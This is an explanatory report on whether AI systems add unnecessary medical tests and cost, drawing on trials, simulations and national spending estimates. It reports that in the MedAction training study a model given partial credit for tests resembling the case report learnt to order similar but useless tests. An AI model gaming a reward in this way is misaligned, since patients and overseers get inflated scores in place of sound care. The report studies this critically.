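On its own, o3 spent 2.6 times as much as the doctors, which is not far from the ratio in the *NEJM AI* study. The panel with a budget was just as accurate as o3 alone and cost 70% less, so most of o3's spending did not improve its accuracy. Removing the panel's budget produced two more correct diagnoses per 100 cases but added $2,339 to the cost of each case, or about $117,000 per extra correct diagnosis.

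One case shows how the panel saved money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending about $3,400. The panel considered what a patient might have swallowed on the ward, asked about it, and confirmed the correct diagnosis for about $800.

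The comparison with doctors is less informative because they were generalists, from the United States and Britain, who were not allowed to use colleagues, reference books, search engines or AI tools. The researchers had to ban searching because the answers are published, but a generalist with such a patient would normally look things up or call a specialist. Comparing o3 alone with the panel is fairer, since both worked under the same conditions.

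The cases are also unusually hard. The journal chooses them because they puzzled experienced doctors, and every patient has a disease to find. None recovers on their own after a few weeks. The simulation therefore can't measure how often a system raises a false alarm in a healthy person, or credit it for recommending no tests.

### Training a model to choose tests

Microsoft changed only how a model was used, but Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained one in *MedAction*. They turned 2,896 published case reports into practice cases. In each case, the model sees the patient's complaint, history and examination findings, then orders one test per turn for up to eight turns. It receives the result, or is told that the test is unavailable if the report doesn't mention it.

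The model first learnt from examples written by stronger models. It then practised by reinforcement learning, with a program scoring each attempt. A correct final diagnosis earned one point. Well-chosen tests earned up to 0.4 more, using this fraction:

test credit = helpful tests ordered ÷ all tests ordered or in the report

A test counts as helpful if it is in the case report and the model's leading diagnosis doesn't move further from the right one after the result. If a report contains five tests and the model orders two of them, both helpful, its credit is 2/5, or 0.4. If it also orders two tests that the report doesn't mention, the credit falls to 2/7, or about 0.29. Extra tests lower the score, whereas medical rubrics that reward completeness often don't penalize them.

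The score doesn't include prices, which Hsu and colleagues added afterwards, at Medicare rates, for 100 rare-disease cases. The last column shows the cost per case divided by the share of correct diagnoses.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average turns | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, before training | 46% | 3.0 | $841 | $1,827 |
| o3-mini, an OpenAI model | 62% | 4.1 | $1,162 | $1,875 |
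| Qwen3.5-27B, after training | 70% | 4.1 | $1,011 | $1,444 |

Training raised the model's cost by $170 per case because it kept investigating for longer, even though its spending per turn fell from about $278 to $244. The trained model made 24 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases, at about $700 for each additional one. A comparison based on cost alone would favor the untrained model, which was wrong more than half the time.

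A doctor's ratings give more direct evidence about needless tests. A smaller model was trained on the same kind of examples but without reinforcement learning. An experienced clinician rated its orders and those of other models in 100 cases, without knowing which model had made them. The clinician judged 18% of the trained model's tests redundant, compared with 36% for o3-mini and 49% for the model before training. The trained model also diagnosed more patients correctly, so removing redundant tests did not reduce accuracy in this case.

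Training meant to reduce unnecessary testing can also cause it. The model tended to order the same common panels whatever the patient's complaint, unless a setting kept its choices varied. In another version, the researchers gave partial credit for tests that resembled those in the case report, and the model learnt to order similar tests that did not help with the diagnosis.

The trained model may have learnt to avoid some tests for the wrong reason. Case reports describe unusual findings and leave out many routine results, so a sensible blood test often came back as "unavailable" and earned no reward. The model was also told that a focused work-up usually takes two to four tests, which may partly explain why it ordered fewer.

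### Limited time and written guidelines

A limit on time can have a similar effect to a limit on money. Avnat and colleagues, whose models ranked preventive services much as doctors did, tested this with two invented patients and two kinds of visit. One visit lasted 40 minutes, and the other lasted 20, with only five left for prevention. For the first patient, a typical participant group (doctors or one of the models) would probably raise 11.5 services in the long visit but only four in the short one. For the second patient, the number fell from nine to four.

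The expected gain in life per chosen service rose from 1.10 to 1.42 years for the first patient and from 1.33 to 1.76 for the second. Most groups therefore dropped less valuable services first, but they also dropped some more valuable ones. Lifestyle advice can add years of life, yet in short visits only 9% of the simulated doctors played by the models would probably have discussed diet, exercise or weight where these applied, compared with 38% of doctors.

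The researchers also asked the models to revise the doctors' average ratings, using three prompts. The first gave only the ratings, the second added the length of the visit, and the third added that and a target number of services. The second prompt made the models most selective. In long visits, their revised choices gained slightly more life per service than the doctors' choices. In short visits, where the doctors had already cut their lists, the typical revision was no better or slightly worse. The services were topics to discuss rather than tests, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about test orders.

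Written guidelines offer another way to limit a model's choices. In *Evidence Is All You Need*, Yao, Chae and colleagues (2024) used the American College of Radiology's advice on which scan, if any, suits each of 224 clinical topics. A language model reads a one-line summary of the patient and picks the closest topic. An ordinary computer program then looks up the recommended scan, so the model never has to decide whether a scan is worthwhile.

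The guidelines take the patient's risk into account. For example, the topic for a suspected clot in the lungs has four versions. One is for patients at low or intermediate risk whose blood test for clots is negative, and it recommends no scan. The other three cover a positive blood test, high risk and pregnancy.

On each of five sets of cases, the two-step method was at least 40% more accurate than asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly for a scan. It also reduced both unnecessary and missed scans. Some mistakes did not change the choice of scan, because similar topics often lead to the same one. For example, a model that confuses a blunt injury with a penetrating one still selects the same set of X-rays.

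However, guidelines did not make the models order less than doctors. Yao and colleagues took 141 emergency scenarios from hospital records and compared models with the clinicians who had treated the patients. A radiologist and two medical students decided which scans were appropriate. The models could recommend up to three scans per patient.

| | Scans per patient | Unnecessary scans | Missed scans |
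|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1.40 | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.74 | 6.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 | 2.00 | 8.1% | 22.2% |

Both models ordered clearly more scans than the clinicians. They also missed more of the scans patients needed, although the difference for Claude could be due to chance. Ordering more scans therefore does not prevent omissions. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may choose topics more accurately.

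The researchers then gave the two-step method's suggestions to medical students and trainee emergency doctors for a random half of 50 simulated cases. Participants chose the right scan 25.0% of the time with suggestions and 15.8% without. Their rate of unnecessary scans did not clearly change.

### Which remedies suit an ordinary visit?

Cost-saving prompts are the only remedy researchers have tried on the ordinary visits where most of the extra testing occurred. The other remedies need more equipment, and their creators tested them on different kinds of patients.

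| Remedy | What it needs | Who the patients were | Check on missed care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-saving prompts | One instruction | 200 outpatient and emergency visits | None reported |
| Microsoft's panel | Prices and several turns | Published diagnostic puzzles | Correct diagnoses |
| MedAction | Retraining and several turns | Published cases, rare diseases for the cost figures | Correct diagnoses |
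| Stating the visit length | One instruction | Two invented patients | Expected years of life |
| Guideline matching | A guideline for each complaint | Case summaries and emergency patients admitted to hospital | Missed scans |

Turn-by-turn systems save money on a difficult case by choosing a better next test. At an ordinary visit, the saving usually has to come from ordering no test at all. Training a model only on patients who have a disease to find does little to teach it when to order none. The developers of MedAction or the Microsoft panel could add patients whose symptoms disappear without treatment, and score a system on whether it waits safely rather than on whether it names a disease.

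Spreading the work over several turns is also harder outside a simulation, where results arrive immediately. A real blood test may take a day and a scan a few weeks, so the system would have to keep track of the patient between visits. A hospital could do this by connecting the system to the medical record, but someone who asks a chatbot one question and closes the window will still get the whole plan at once.

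Guideline matching avoids that problem but works only where a relevant guideline exists. Yao and colleagues left out patients for whom the radiologists had no relevant advice. Their method also covers only scans, so it would not have stopped the systems in the *NEJM AI* study from adding thyroid and cholesterol tests. Similar lists exist for some blood tests, including in Choosing Wisely, but many complaints at an ordinary visit don't match any entry.

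A system could combine these remedies by looking up a guideline where one exists, applying a cost-saving prompt where none does, and suggesting expensive tests only after the results of cheap ones have come back. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on ordinary visits.

### Why the bill is not enough

A model can lower the bill by choosing tests better or by cutting them at random. Suppose two models each recommend 100 equally priced tests, of which patients need 20, and a prompt makes both cut their lists to 40. Their bills are now identical, but if one ranks tests perfectly and the other cuts at random, the first keeps all 20 needed tests and the second keeps about eight.

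Accuracy alone can mislead too, as o3's $7,850 work-ups show. Researchers therefore need to report both costs and missed diagnoses for the same patients under the same prompt. For ordinary visits, they should also count false alarms, which the number of correct diagnoses doesn't reflect.

Missed diagnoses are harder to measure than prices. A researcher can price a care plan the same day, but may have to follow patients for months to learn who was ill. A prompt that tells a model to order less could also look safe in a study of a few hundred ordinary visits only because few of the patients were seriously ill.

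## What happens when doctors and patients act on the advice?

Doctors and patients can ignore a chatbot's advice to order a test, so spending could rise by much less than the $216 per visit in the *NEJM AI* study. Testing barely changed in clinics where researchers have observed clinicians using an LLM. It is much less clear what happens when patients follow a chatbot's advice without seeing a clinician.

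### Health workers in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, the Nigerian study mentioned earlier, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues followed 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano in the first half of 2025. Community health workers with a three-year diploma wrote care plans and could revise them after feedback from an LLM. A physician then saw each patient independently, wrote a separate plan and treated the patient. The researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia if the physician had not ordered them. After seeing all the results, the physician rated the health worker's first and final plans blind.

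Nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the study measured what they would have ordered. The LLM's instructions resembled a cost-saving prompt. They allowed it to recommend tests only when critical to diagnosis or treatment, listed the seven available tests and ruled out scans.

After reading the feedback, health workers changed the test orders in 33% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. They said the LLM had helped them provide better care at 95% of visits.

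The table shows the number of orders for the three conditions among patients eligible for the researchers' tests. The last column shows how many were for patients who turned out to have the condition. The researchers knew of 79 such cases in all.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia | All orders | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers alone | 364 | 31 | 48 | 443 | 19 |
| Health workers with LLM feedback | 334 | 46 | 75 | 455 | 20 |
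| Physicians | 147 | 15 | 22 | 184 | 16 |

Testing for these conditions rose by about 3% overall, because health workers added slightly more tests for urinary infection and anaemia than they dropped for malaria. Feedback did not make the tests better targeted, as about 4% of the health workers' orders found a case with or without it, compared with about 9% of the physicians' orders. The 27 extra anaemia tests found one case, while testing 27 eligible adults at random would have found about three.

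Some of the extra tests may have been worthwhile. At 50 cents each, the 15 extra urine tests cost $7.50 and found one infection. They easily pass the testing rule unless the patients' time or the harm from needless antibiotics outweighs the benefit. The physicians' choices were also an imperfect standard, since they ordered tests for only 16 of the 79 cases.

Most of the 30 dropped malaria tests were unnecessary, but one would have been positive. In that case, the LLM had advised the health worker to confirm a positive test before starting treatment, but the health worker dropped the test and kept the malaria drug.

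### Better notes, similar care

The physicians who had seen the patients thought the feedback made little difference. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions did not clearly reduce that share. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but tests the physicians considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

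Academic physicians who read only the written records of 59 of the patients judged that the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. The share fell by only four points in the on-site physicians' ratings for the same patients, and that drop could be due to chance.

Much of this disagreement seems to have concerned high blood pressure. The feedback led health workers to do more about it, and the academic reviewers expected a larger health benefit from this than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have judged the long-term risk better, but the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more treatment would work for them. Abaluck and colleagues chose these 59 patients because the on-site ratings were unusually bad or had changed a lot, so the disagreement may be smaller for other patients. Even so,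 a panel that rated the *NEJM AI* plans from notes alone might approve additions that a doctor who had met the patient would reject.

Studies of an LLM tool in Kenya show a similar contrast between results in records and results in patients. The tool, AI Consult, checks what a clinician types into the medical record and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool.

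Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then studied patient outcomes in the same chain. Their trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 52 clinicians to use a version of AI Consult based on GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. Reviewers again gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians worked without it. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers found no clear effect on treatment failure.

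The Kenyan trial counted only some kinds of testing. Clinicians with the tool tested 5.1% of patients they considered at risk of diabetes, and those without it tested 5.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 per patient lower with the tool, more than the $0.04 the LLM cost to run. Agweyu and colleagues compared spending on medicines but not on tests or referrals, so the trial doesn't show whether total costs fell.

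A trial at two hospitals in western China also found no clear change in testing. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot asked about symptoms and sent the specialist a report with a possible diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations after the chatbot were 29% shorter, at 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4, but the specialists' notes showed no significant difference in the tests they ordered.

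The chatbot's suggested tests agreed with the specialist's notes in 70.7% of cases. Most of the remaining notes gave nothing to compare the suggestions with, and outright disagreement was rare. However, Tao and colleagues defined agreement broadly, so some of the chatbot's lists may have been longer than the specialists'. Hospital specialists also see few of the minor complaints for which the systems in the *NEJM AI* study added tests.

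### Do clinicians reject the bad suggestions?

Health workers in Nigeria hardly distinguished between the LLM's good and bad test suggestions, so stable test numbers don't necessarily mean that clinicians rejected unnecessary ones. The LLM suggested almost one change to the tests per patient. Of these changes, 40% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 53% would have moved it further away. Health workers made 48% of the changes that brought their plan closer and 45% of those that moved it away. These figures are approximate because GPT-5 classified the changes and the physician's plan was not always right.

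Information missing from the notes explains only part of the bad test advice. Abaluck and colleagues generated the feedback again, this time giving the LLM the physician's description of the patient's symptoms and examination. Per 100 patients, suggestions that brought the tests closer to the physician's rose from 37 to 47, and those that moved them further away fell from 49 to 42.

The Kenyan clinicians often made the opposite mistake and ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which warn of a serious problem, and judged 92% of them fully or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Letting clinicians discard suggestions is therefore useful only when they can tell which ones are wrong.

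Fully trained doctors might do better than health workers with a diploma, but they can be misled too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 decisions with help from an LLM. The invitation did not mention that some of the LLM's answers were wrong. The help made the physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on some of the wrong answers. The questions covered skin conditions rather than whole care plans, so they don't show how often a doctor would accept an unnecessary blood test.

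The best-known trial of LLM help with care plans is *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). Goh and colleagues gave 92 US physicians up to five written cases, based on real patients, in which information appeared in stages. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as medical reference sites, and the rest had only the usual ones. Experts had written a scoring guide for each case.

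| | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 35.7 |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 43.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 43.7 |

Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. They tended to write longer answers, and adjusting for length reduced their advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7. Potential harm was similar in both groups, and raters judged that about 8% of answers could cause severe harm.

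The trial cannot show whether GPT-4 led to more testing, because it did not report how many tests each group ordered and its scoring did not penalise wrong answers. A physician who copied three unnecessary tests from GPT-4 would have lost no points, and might have gained some if one was in the scoring guide. The trial also ended in April 2024, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

None of these studies shows how much of the excess ordering in the *NEJM AI* study would remain after a doctor reviewed the AI's plan. The Nigerian result is reassuring about the number of tests, but the LLM had strict instructions and a short list of tests to choose from. The health workers were also already ordering more than twice as many tests as the physicians, which left less room for an increase. To measure this, researchers could show AI-written plans to a randomly chosen group of US doctors at ordinary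 visits, then compare the number of tests and referrals they ordered with the number ordered by doctors who saw no plan.

### How many patients ask a chatbot?

One in six American adults consults a chatbot about their health at least once a month, according to surveys cited in Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

Fewer surveys cover what people do after getting AI advice. In February 2026 Invitro, a Russian company that sells laboratory tests, published a survey about AI and health. Hi-News.ru reports that about a quarter of respondents used AI to plan which tests to have, and 20.9% said they would definitely have extra tests if AI advised it. More than half used AI to interpret their results. Invitro profits when people buy tests, and its respondents may be more interested in testing than most Russians. The 20.9% were also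 only saying what they intended to do, and some would probably change their minds when they saw the price.

A US survey suggests that some patients already order their own laboratory tests for AI to analyse. Testing.com, a commercial website about medical tests, surveyed 1,000 US adults in April 2026 for *1 in 3 Americans say AI diagnosed a health problem*. One in four said they had ordered tests specifically for AI analysis, and one in six said they had replaced their primary care doctor with AI and urgent care clinics. All respondents had seen a healthcare provider in the past year, so they do not represent adults who avoid doctors.

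AI can also lead people to skip tests. In West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, 19% of people who had used AI for health information said it had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure. In the same group, 22% thought it had helped them catch a health problem earlier, and 11% said it had given advice they considered unsafe. Patients usually cannot tell whether a test they skipped was unnecessary, so the 19% may include some who needed it. The outcome questions did not cover tests people took because of AI, so we cannot tell from the survey whether chatbots increase or reduce testing overall.

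### Deciding where to seek care

Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people choose the right level of care. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do if these happened at home. Participants answered on a five-point scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they normally would, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

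People who used the chatbots chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people who didn't use them. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The chatbots chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average when given the full descriptions directly.

Part of the difficulty was communication between participants and the models. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct. Like the Nigerian health workers, they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

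Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two participants sent the model very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched that January, without human users. The researchers wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and what relatives said, which produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases,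 its advice was more likely to change when friends or family played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care.

The tool was also right in only 35% of non-urgent cases, presumably because it sent many people to a clinician when they could have stayed home. A chatbot can therefore both create unnecessary visits and miss emergencies. Similarly, the systems in the care-plan studies added tests for minor complaints but left out important advice.

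Newer models seem to do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three of them on 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of which were high-risk.

| | Too relaxed, all questions | Too cautious, all questions | Too relaxed, high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% | 16% |
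| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% | 22% |

These rates are much lower than ChatGPT Health's, but the questions were different and covered only one part of medicine. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves, so the study did not test whether worried people would provide the right details or follow the advice. In the British experiment, much of the models' advantage disappeared at those steps.

### Buying a test without a doctor

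A clinician can avoid an unnecessary test by examining the patient, asking another question or deciding to wait. If the test is done anyway, the clinician can recognise that a slightly abnormal value means little and prevent a cascade of follow-up care. Clinicians often fail to do either, but a patient who buys a test directly has neither safeguard.

This matters most for blood tests. Patients generally need a clinician's approval for a CT scan or a prescription medicine, but commercial laboratories in many places sell ordinary blood tests to anyone. These include the blood counts, metabolic panels, thyroid tests and cholesterol tests that the AI systems in the *NEJM AI* study recommended so often.

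Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 healthy people to have a comprehensive metabolic panel, the 14 measurements described earlier. In the Invitro survey, 20.9% of people said they would definitely buy the test, and if the same share buy it here, 209 people have it. About 107 of them would get at least one value outside the normal range, according to the earlier calculation, which somewhat overstates the number. Many of those 107 would probably ask the chatbot what the abnormal value means, and it might recommend another test.

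Patients who want more certainty have another reason to buy tests. Ranji notes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that ChatGPT Health gave more accurate advice when the case included laboratory results or vital signs such as blood pressure, so a patient could reasonably conclude that more results would produce better advice. But people can take their own temperature or blood pressure at home for almost nothing, and a broad blood panel is a poor substitute for the one test that would answer the question.

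Patients who buy tests directly also usually pay the full price, which discourages testing in a way that is often missing in a clinic. Someone who would accept a free thyroid test from a doctor may decide against spending $40 on one. But price deters a poor patient who needs the test more than a rich patient who doesn't, and neither can easily tell whether they need it. A patient who gets a cautious answer can also keep asking until the chatbot recommends the test, as the simulated emergency patients did with many models.

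## What could it do to health spending?

If US doctors followed all the extra advice that AI systems gave in the *NEJM AI* study, at every visit, spending would rise by roughly $216 billion a year. The real increase would be smaller because doctors will not follow all of it. How much smaller depends mainly on how often doctors consult AI and what share of its extra orders they carry out, and nobody has measured either.

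### From one visit to the whole country

The yearly cost is the product of four numbers:

extra spending = excess per visit × visits per year × share of visits where the doctor consults AI × share of its extra orders that the doctor carries out

The excess is the $216 per visit measured for the general-purpose systems, and one billion is a fair round figure for annual visits. CDC's archived page *Ambulatory Care Use and Physician office visits* gives 990.8 million visits to doctors' offices a year. *Total Utilization and Mean Expenses per Visit*, from AHRQ, the federal agency for health care research, gives 1.068 billion for 2014.

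Surveys are only a rough guide to how often doctors consult AI, because they report shares of doctors rather than shares of visits. Two thirds of US physicians use LLMs in their practice and one in five asks them for second opinions, according to PPC Land. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* cites a March 2026 report in which 74% of physicians used AI daily. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and asks a chatbot about one of them is a daily user but consults AI at only 5% of visits. Some daily users may only have it write their notes. The low case below assumes that doctors consult AI at 10% of visits, and the high case assumes 50%.

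Results from the Nigerian clinics suggest a range for the share of extra orders that doctors would carry out. Health workers there made almost half of the LLM's suggested changes to tests, but the total number of tests rose by only about 3%. The high case assumes a share of half, and the low case assumes 5%.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Excess per visit | $216 | $216 |
| Visits per year | 1 billion | 1 billion |
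| Visits where the doctor consults AI | 10% | 50% |
| Extra orders carried out | 5% | 50% |
| Extra spending per year | about $1.1 billion | $54 billion |
| Share of US health spending | 0.02% | 1% |

The last row uses total US health spending in 2024, which was $5.3 trillion (Medical Economics, 2026). The high case is 50 times the low one, entirely because the two unmeasured shares differ between them.

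The number of visits matters much less. Adding hospital outpatient and emergency visits would raise the total by about a fifth, and adding office visits to clinicians other than physicians would nearly double it. In the other direction, Trilliant Health's *Examining CMS's National Health Expenditure Estimates for 2024* puts overall visits in 2024 at 8% below 2019.

The $216 excess is also uncertain. If doctors left a quarter of their orders out of their notes, and a quarter of the AI systems' orders were only suggestions, it would be about $106 and the high case would fall to $27 billion. With the strict cost-saving prompt, which left an excess of about $39, the high case would be about $10 billion.

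Multiplying by an average also assumes that doctors consult AI at typical visits. They probably consult it more often about puzzling patients, for whom they would order tests anyway, whereas much of the excess in the study came from visits where the doctor ordered no tests. The estimate would therefore be too high for a chatbot that doctors open when they are stuck. It would be more accurate for software that comments on every patient's record, including those of patients with routine complaints such as sore shoulders.

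### What the sum leaves out

The estimate leaves out new medicines, which the study did not price, and care cascades, the follow-up care that tests lead to. Tests made up about half of the excess, or $26 billion in the high case. If each of those dollars led to another dollar of follow-up, the total would rise from $54 billion to $80 billion. This correction is a guess, because studies of cascades found anything from very little follow-up to about $10 for each dollar of tests.

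Prices above Medicare rates would raise the total too. If private insurers paid for half of the extra orders at twice the Medicare rate, the high case would be $81 billion before counting any cascades.

Patients who consult a chatbot on their own could also raise spending. The average visit to a physician's office cost $222 in 2014, according to AHRQ. If a chatbot sends someone to the doctor for a complaint that would have gone away, that visit adds about as much spending as all the extra orders at one visit in the *NEJM AI* study, even if the doctor orders nothing.

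Earlier diagnosis could save some money on treatment, but usually not enough to pay for the testing. *The AI healthcare paradox* (2026), by the employee benefits consultancy WTW, points out that all recommended cancer screening costs less than $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life in full health. That makes the screening worth buying by a common standard, but it still raises total spending. If the AI systems' extra tests found cancers as efficiently as recommended screening does, they could be good value and still make health care more expensive.

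### Higher bills for the same care

Most of the public argument about AI and health costs in autumn 2026 was about billing, which is a different problem from ordering too many tests. Hospitals receive more for a patient with several recorded conditions than for a patient with one. Suppose someone has a bowel operation and a blood test shows mild anaemia. If software finds that result in the record and adds anaemia to the bill, the insurer may pay more for the same operation and medicines.

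The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association represents 31 health insurers that cover more than 100 million people. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports the association's estimate that more intensive billing for hospital stays cost these insurers $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. That is a little under $5 per member per year. Among patients having major bowel surgery, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and recorded excess acid in the body rose by 33%. More patients were diagnosed with anaemia, but blood transfusions did not increase. The insurers concluded that diagnoses rose because AI was finding more conditions to bill for, not because patients were sicker. An earlier estimate by the association tied about $2.3 billion of spending nationwide to such billing.

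Hospitals dispute this. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusation "unsubstantiated" and attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to sicker, more complex patients. The companies that sell the software say doctors failed to record many conditions for years and AI is correcting the omission, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

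The transfusion figures are inconclusive, because mild anaemia seldom needs a transfusion and accurate recording of mild cases would produce the same pattern. Digital Health Insights notes that the insurers' earlier research did not establish whether the hospitals used AI tools, or which ones. Both sides also have money at stake. A 55% rise in under three years is too fast for ageing to explain, so a change in recording seems likely, but AI's part in it is unproven.

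The best-known official forecast is also about billing. Mehmet Oz runs the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare. On 23 September 2026 he told a conference run by the software company Oracle that AI would be "inflationary" in the short term because it would "turbocharge" existing billing systems. He expects long-term savings to make up for it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). His forecast neither supports nor contradicts the *NEJM AI* result, since a hospital can bill more for the same blood test even if no AI recommended it.

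### Paying for each service

Most US insurers pay separately for each visit, test or procedure, a system called fee-for-service. In *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, Kocher, Zhao and Duffy argue that under this system AI is more likely to raise spending than to slow it in the short to medium term. They expect large improvements in access and quality, but argue that hospitals and insurers with few competitors have little reason to pass savings on, and that providers earn more by using AI to deliver more services. Their paper is a thought exercise based on economics and industry practice, not a measurement. Bob Kocher, who is also a partner at the investment firm Venrock, predicts in Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) that AI will increase both the number of services and the amount billed for them.

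Under fee-for-service, a clinic can profit from the extra tests an AI suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer pays a clinic $60 for a blood panel that costs the clinic $20 to run. The clinic earns $40 each time it follows an AI suggestion to order the panel. If it instead received a fixed monthly sum for each patient, following the same suggestion would cost it $20.

The other is how insurers set the fees. Caroline Pearson heads the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology. She explains in *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (Shryock, 2026) that fees generally reflect the time and effort a clinician needs. Software can repeat a service at almost no extra cost, so a company can repeatedly bill a fee meant for a person's time. Pearson says this already happens with remote monitoring, in which patients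 send in readings such as blood pressure from home.

Fee-for-service doesn't make over-testing inevitable, however. Most of the doctors in the *NEJM AI* study presumably worked under it, but they ordered no tests at two thirds of visits. Many doctors earn nothing from a test that an outside laboratory runs. Fee-for-service mainly gives doctors one less reason to decline when an AI tool suggests another test.

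The best-known optimistic estimate is that wider use of AI could save 5 to 10% of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. It comes from Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*. The estimate covers specific uses of existing technology that organisations could adopt within five years without reducing quality or access. Three of the four authors worked at McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on such changes, and the fourth was the Harvard economist David Cutler. Cutler and Sahni returned to the subject in August 2026 with other co-authors, in *The Value Opportunity from Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Health Care Spending*.

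The 2023 estimate and Kocher's argument can both be right, because the estimate is of what AI could save and Kocher's argument is about what organisations will do with it. A hospital that uses AI to cut its paperwork can lower its prices or keep the savings. *AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the net effect depends on whether those who pay for care or those who sell it use AI better. It also notes that eliminating unnecessary care would sharply cut doctors' and hospitals' income, so they are more likely to use AI to justify extra care.

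Even the high case of $54 billion is only about a quarter of the lowest savings estimate, so AI could add many unnecessary tests and still reduce total spending if the savings materialised. There is little evidence yet about whether they will. At a panel of health economists covered by AJMC, Hannah Neprash named call centres, clinical notes and insurers' advance approval of treatment as places where AI might save money, but said nobody yet knows how it affects spending across the whole system.

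### Who would have to change?

The *NEJM AI* study recommends keeping a clinician who has seen the patient between the AI system and the order. This would apply to hospitals, clinics and companies that offer care online, but not to a patient who asks a chatbot and buys a blood test directly. It also works only if the clinician is attentive, and Pearson warns that people find it harder to stay focused as they rely more on AI. She also says that some payment codes already cover a doctor's review of AI-analysed data, and a fee for each review could reward doctors for approving advice quickly.

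The rule already has exceptions. Pearson describes a pilot in Utah where the company Doctronic is testing AI for prescribing medicines. The idea is that insurers would pay for the prescriptions directly. In most cases it is unclear who would be liable if such a system made a mistake. Prescribing tools generally have to operate under a doctor's malpractice insurance, and many doctors want the developer to be liable instead.

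Hospitals could also measure over-ordering before they buy a system by running each candidate on a sample of their own past visits, pricing its plans, and having doctors check what it added or left out. The choice could matter, since the plans from the cheapest and most expensive systems in the study differed by $390 per visit. If a clinic had 100,000 visits a year, and its doctors consulted AI at 10% of them and carried out half of its extra orders, that difference would come to almost $2 million a year.

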